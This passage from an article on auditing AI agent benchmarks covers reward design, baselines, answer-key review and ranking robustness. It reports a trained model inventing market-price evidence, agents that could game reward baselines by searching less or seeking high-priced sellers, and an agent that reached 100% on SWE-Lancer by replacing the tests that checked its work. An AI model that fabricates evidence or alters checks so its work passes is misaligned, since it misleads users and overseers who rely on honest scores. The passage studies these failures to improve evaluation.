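Whether the training helped users depends on how much they needed the meeting. The trained agent's average score was about 0.27 higher than the other copy's, but it missed 18 more meetings in every 100. By this rough calculation, the training was worthwhile unless having a meeting at all mattered more than about one and a half times as much as getting the best slot instead of the worst, which could easily be true for a user trying to see a doctor.

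The reward ignored conduct, so it also didn't discourage invented evidence. After the model studied the example conversations about second-hand goods, it referred to market prices in 29.6% of its messages, up from 3.7%. The simulation gave it no information about comparable prices, and the researchers acknowledge that it made up some of these references.

An agent could also learn to change the baseline. Suppose the ceiling is the cheapest offer the agent found, and searching carries a small penalty. An agent that finds washing machines at $560 and $640 and buys the cheaper one gets full marks for its purchase. If it had searched longer and bought one for $510, it would have received the same marks but a larger penalty, so training on this reward would lead it to search less.

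A floor based on the seller's opening price has a similar flaw. If the reward is the discount from that price, the agent earns far more for bargaining one seller down from $900 to $560 than for bargaining another down from $500 to $480, so it would learn to seek out sellers who start high. Developers can prevent both problems by setting the ceiling and floor from information the agent can't influence.

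### Auditing a benchmark

The first step is to run agents whose scores the grader can predict. In the washing machine example, with no purchase as the floor and the $480 machine as the ceiling, their average scores should be:

| Test agent | Expected score | What a different score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 | The grader rewards inaction |
| Buys from a random shop | 0.69 | The grader's prices differ from the shops' prices |
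| Checks two random shops and buys from the cheaper one | 0.89 | The search tool hides or repeats some shops |
| Oracle | 1 | The key is wrong or the software has a bug |

Without a baseline, an average score of 0.85 on such tasks could look impressive, even though an agent that checked two shops at random would do better. If a simple rule matches the best models on a measure, as it does on deal rate in TERMS-Bench, that measure can't show which model is better. For negotiations, the grader should also check that the counterparty bargains harder when given a stronger incentive to make a profit.

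Next, the grader should investigate every score above the ceiling. The agent may have found a better option than any in the key, or it may have had information that the oracle lacked, as when models that knew the seller's limit beat the oracle in TERMS-Bench. To allow this check, the software has to store scores before capping them at 1.

An agent may also score well because it had access to the answers. HAL removed one type of agent from *TAU-bench Airline* in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, by replacing the tests that checked its work.

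The third step is to recheck disputed answer keys, starting with tasks that every strong agent fails and those where several agents give the same "wrong" answer. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, corrected 28 tasks, after which at least one agent could solve every task. The grader should also review a sample of passes, because checking only failures misses keys that reward agents for doing nothing.

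Reviewers shouldn't know which model gave which answer, especially if they work for a company whose model is in the test. The answer key should include every acceptable outcome. The grader should then score every model again and give the benchmark a new version number. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show when a change requires agents to repeat the test.

The last step is to vary the baseline and check whether the rankings change. The grader can try another reasonable ceiling or floor, since a single offer that nobody could find can nearly halve an agent's share of the surplus. Changing the counterparty is worth the extra effort if the agent will have to bargain with strangers. The grader can also score disputed tasks that nobody can settle, such as the cabin upgrade, once as passes and once as failures. If the same model leads both times, the grader can rank the models without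 resolving the dispute. If the leader changes, the grader should publish both rankings and explain which decision makes them differ.
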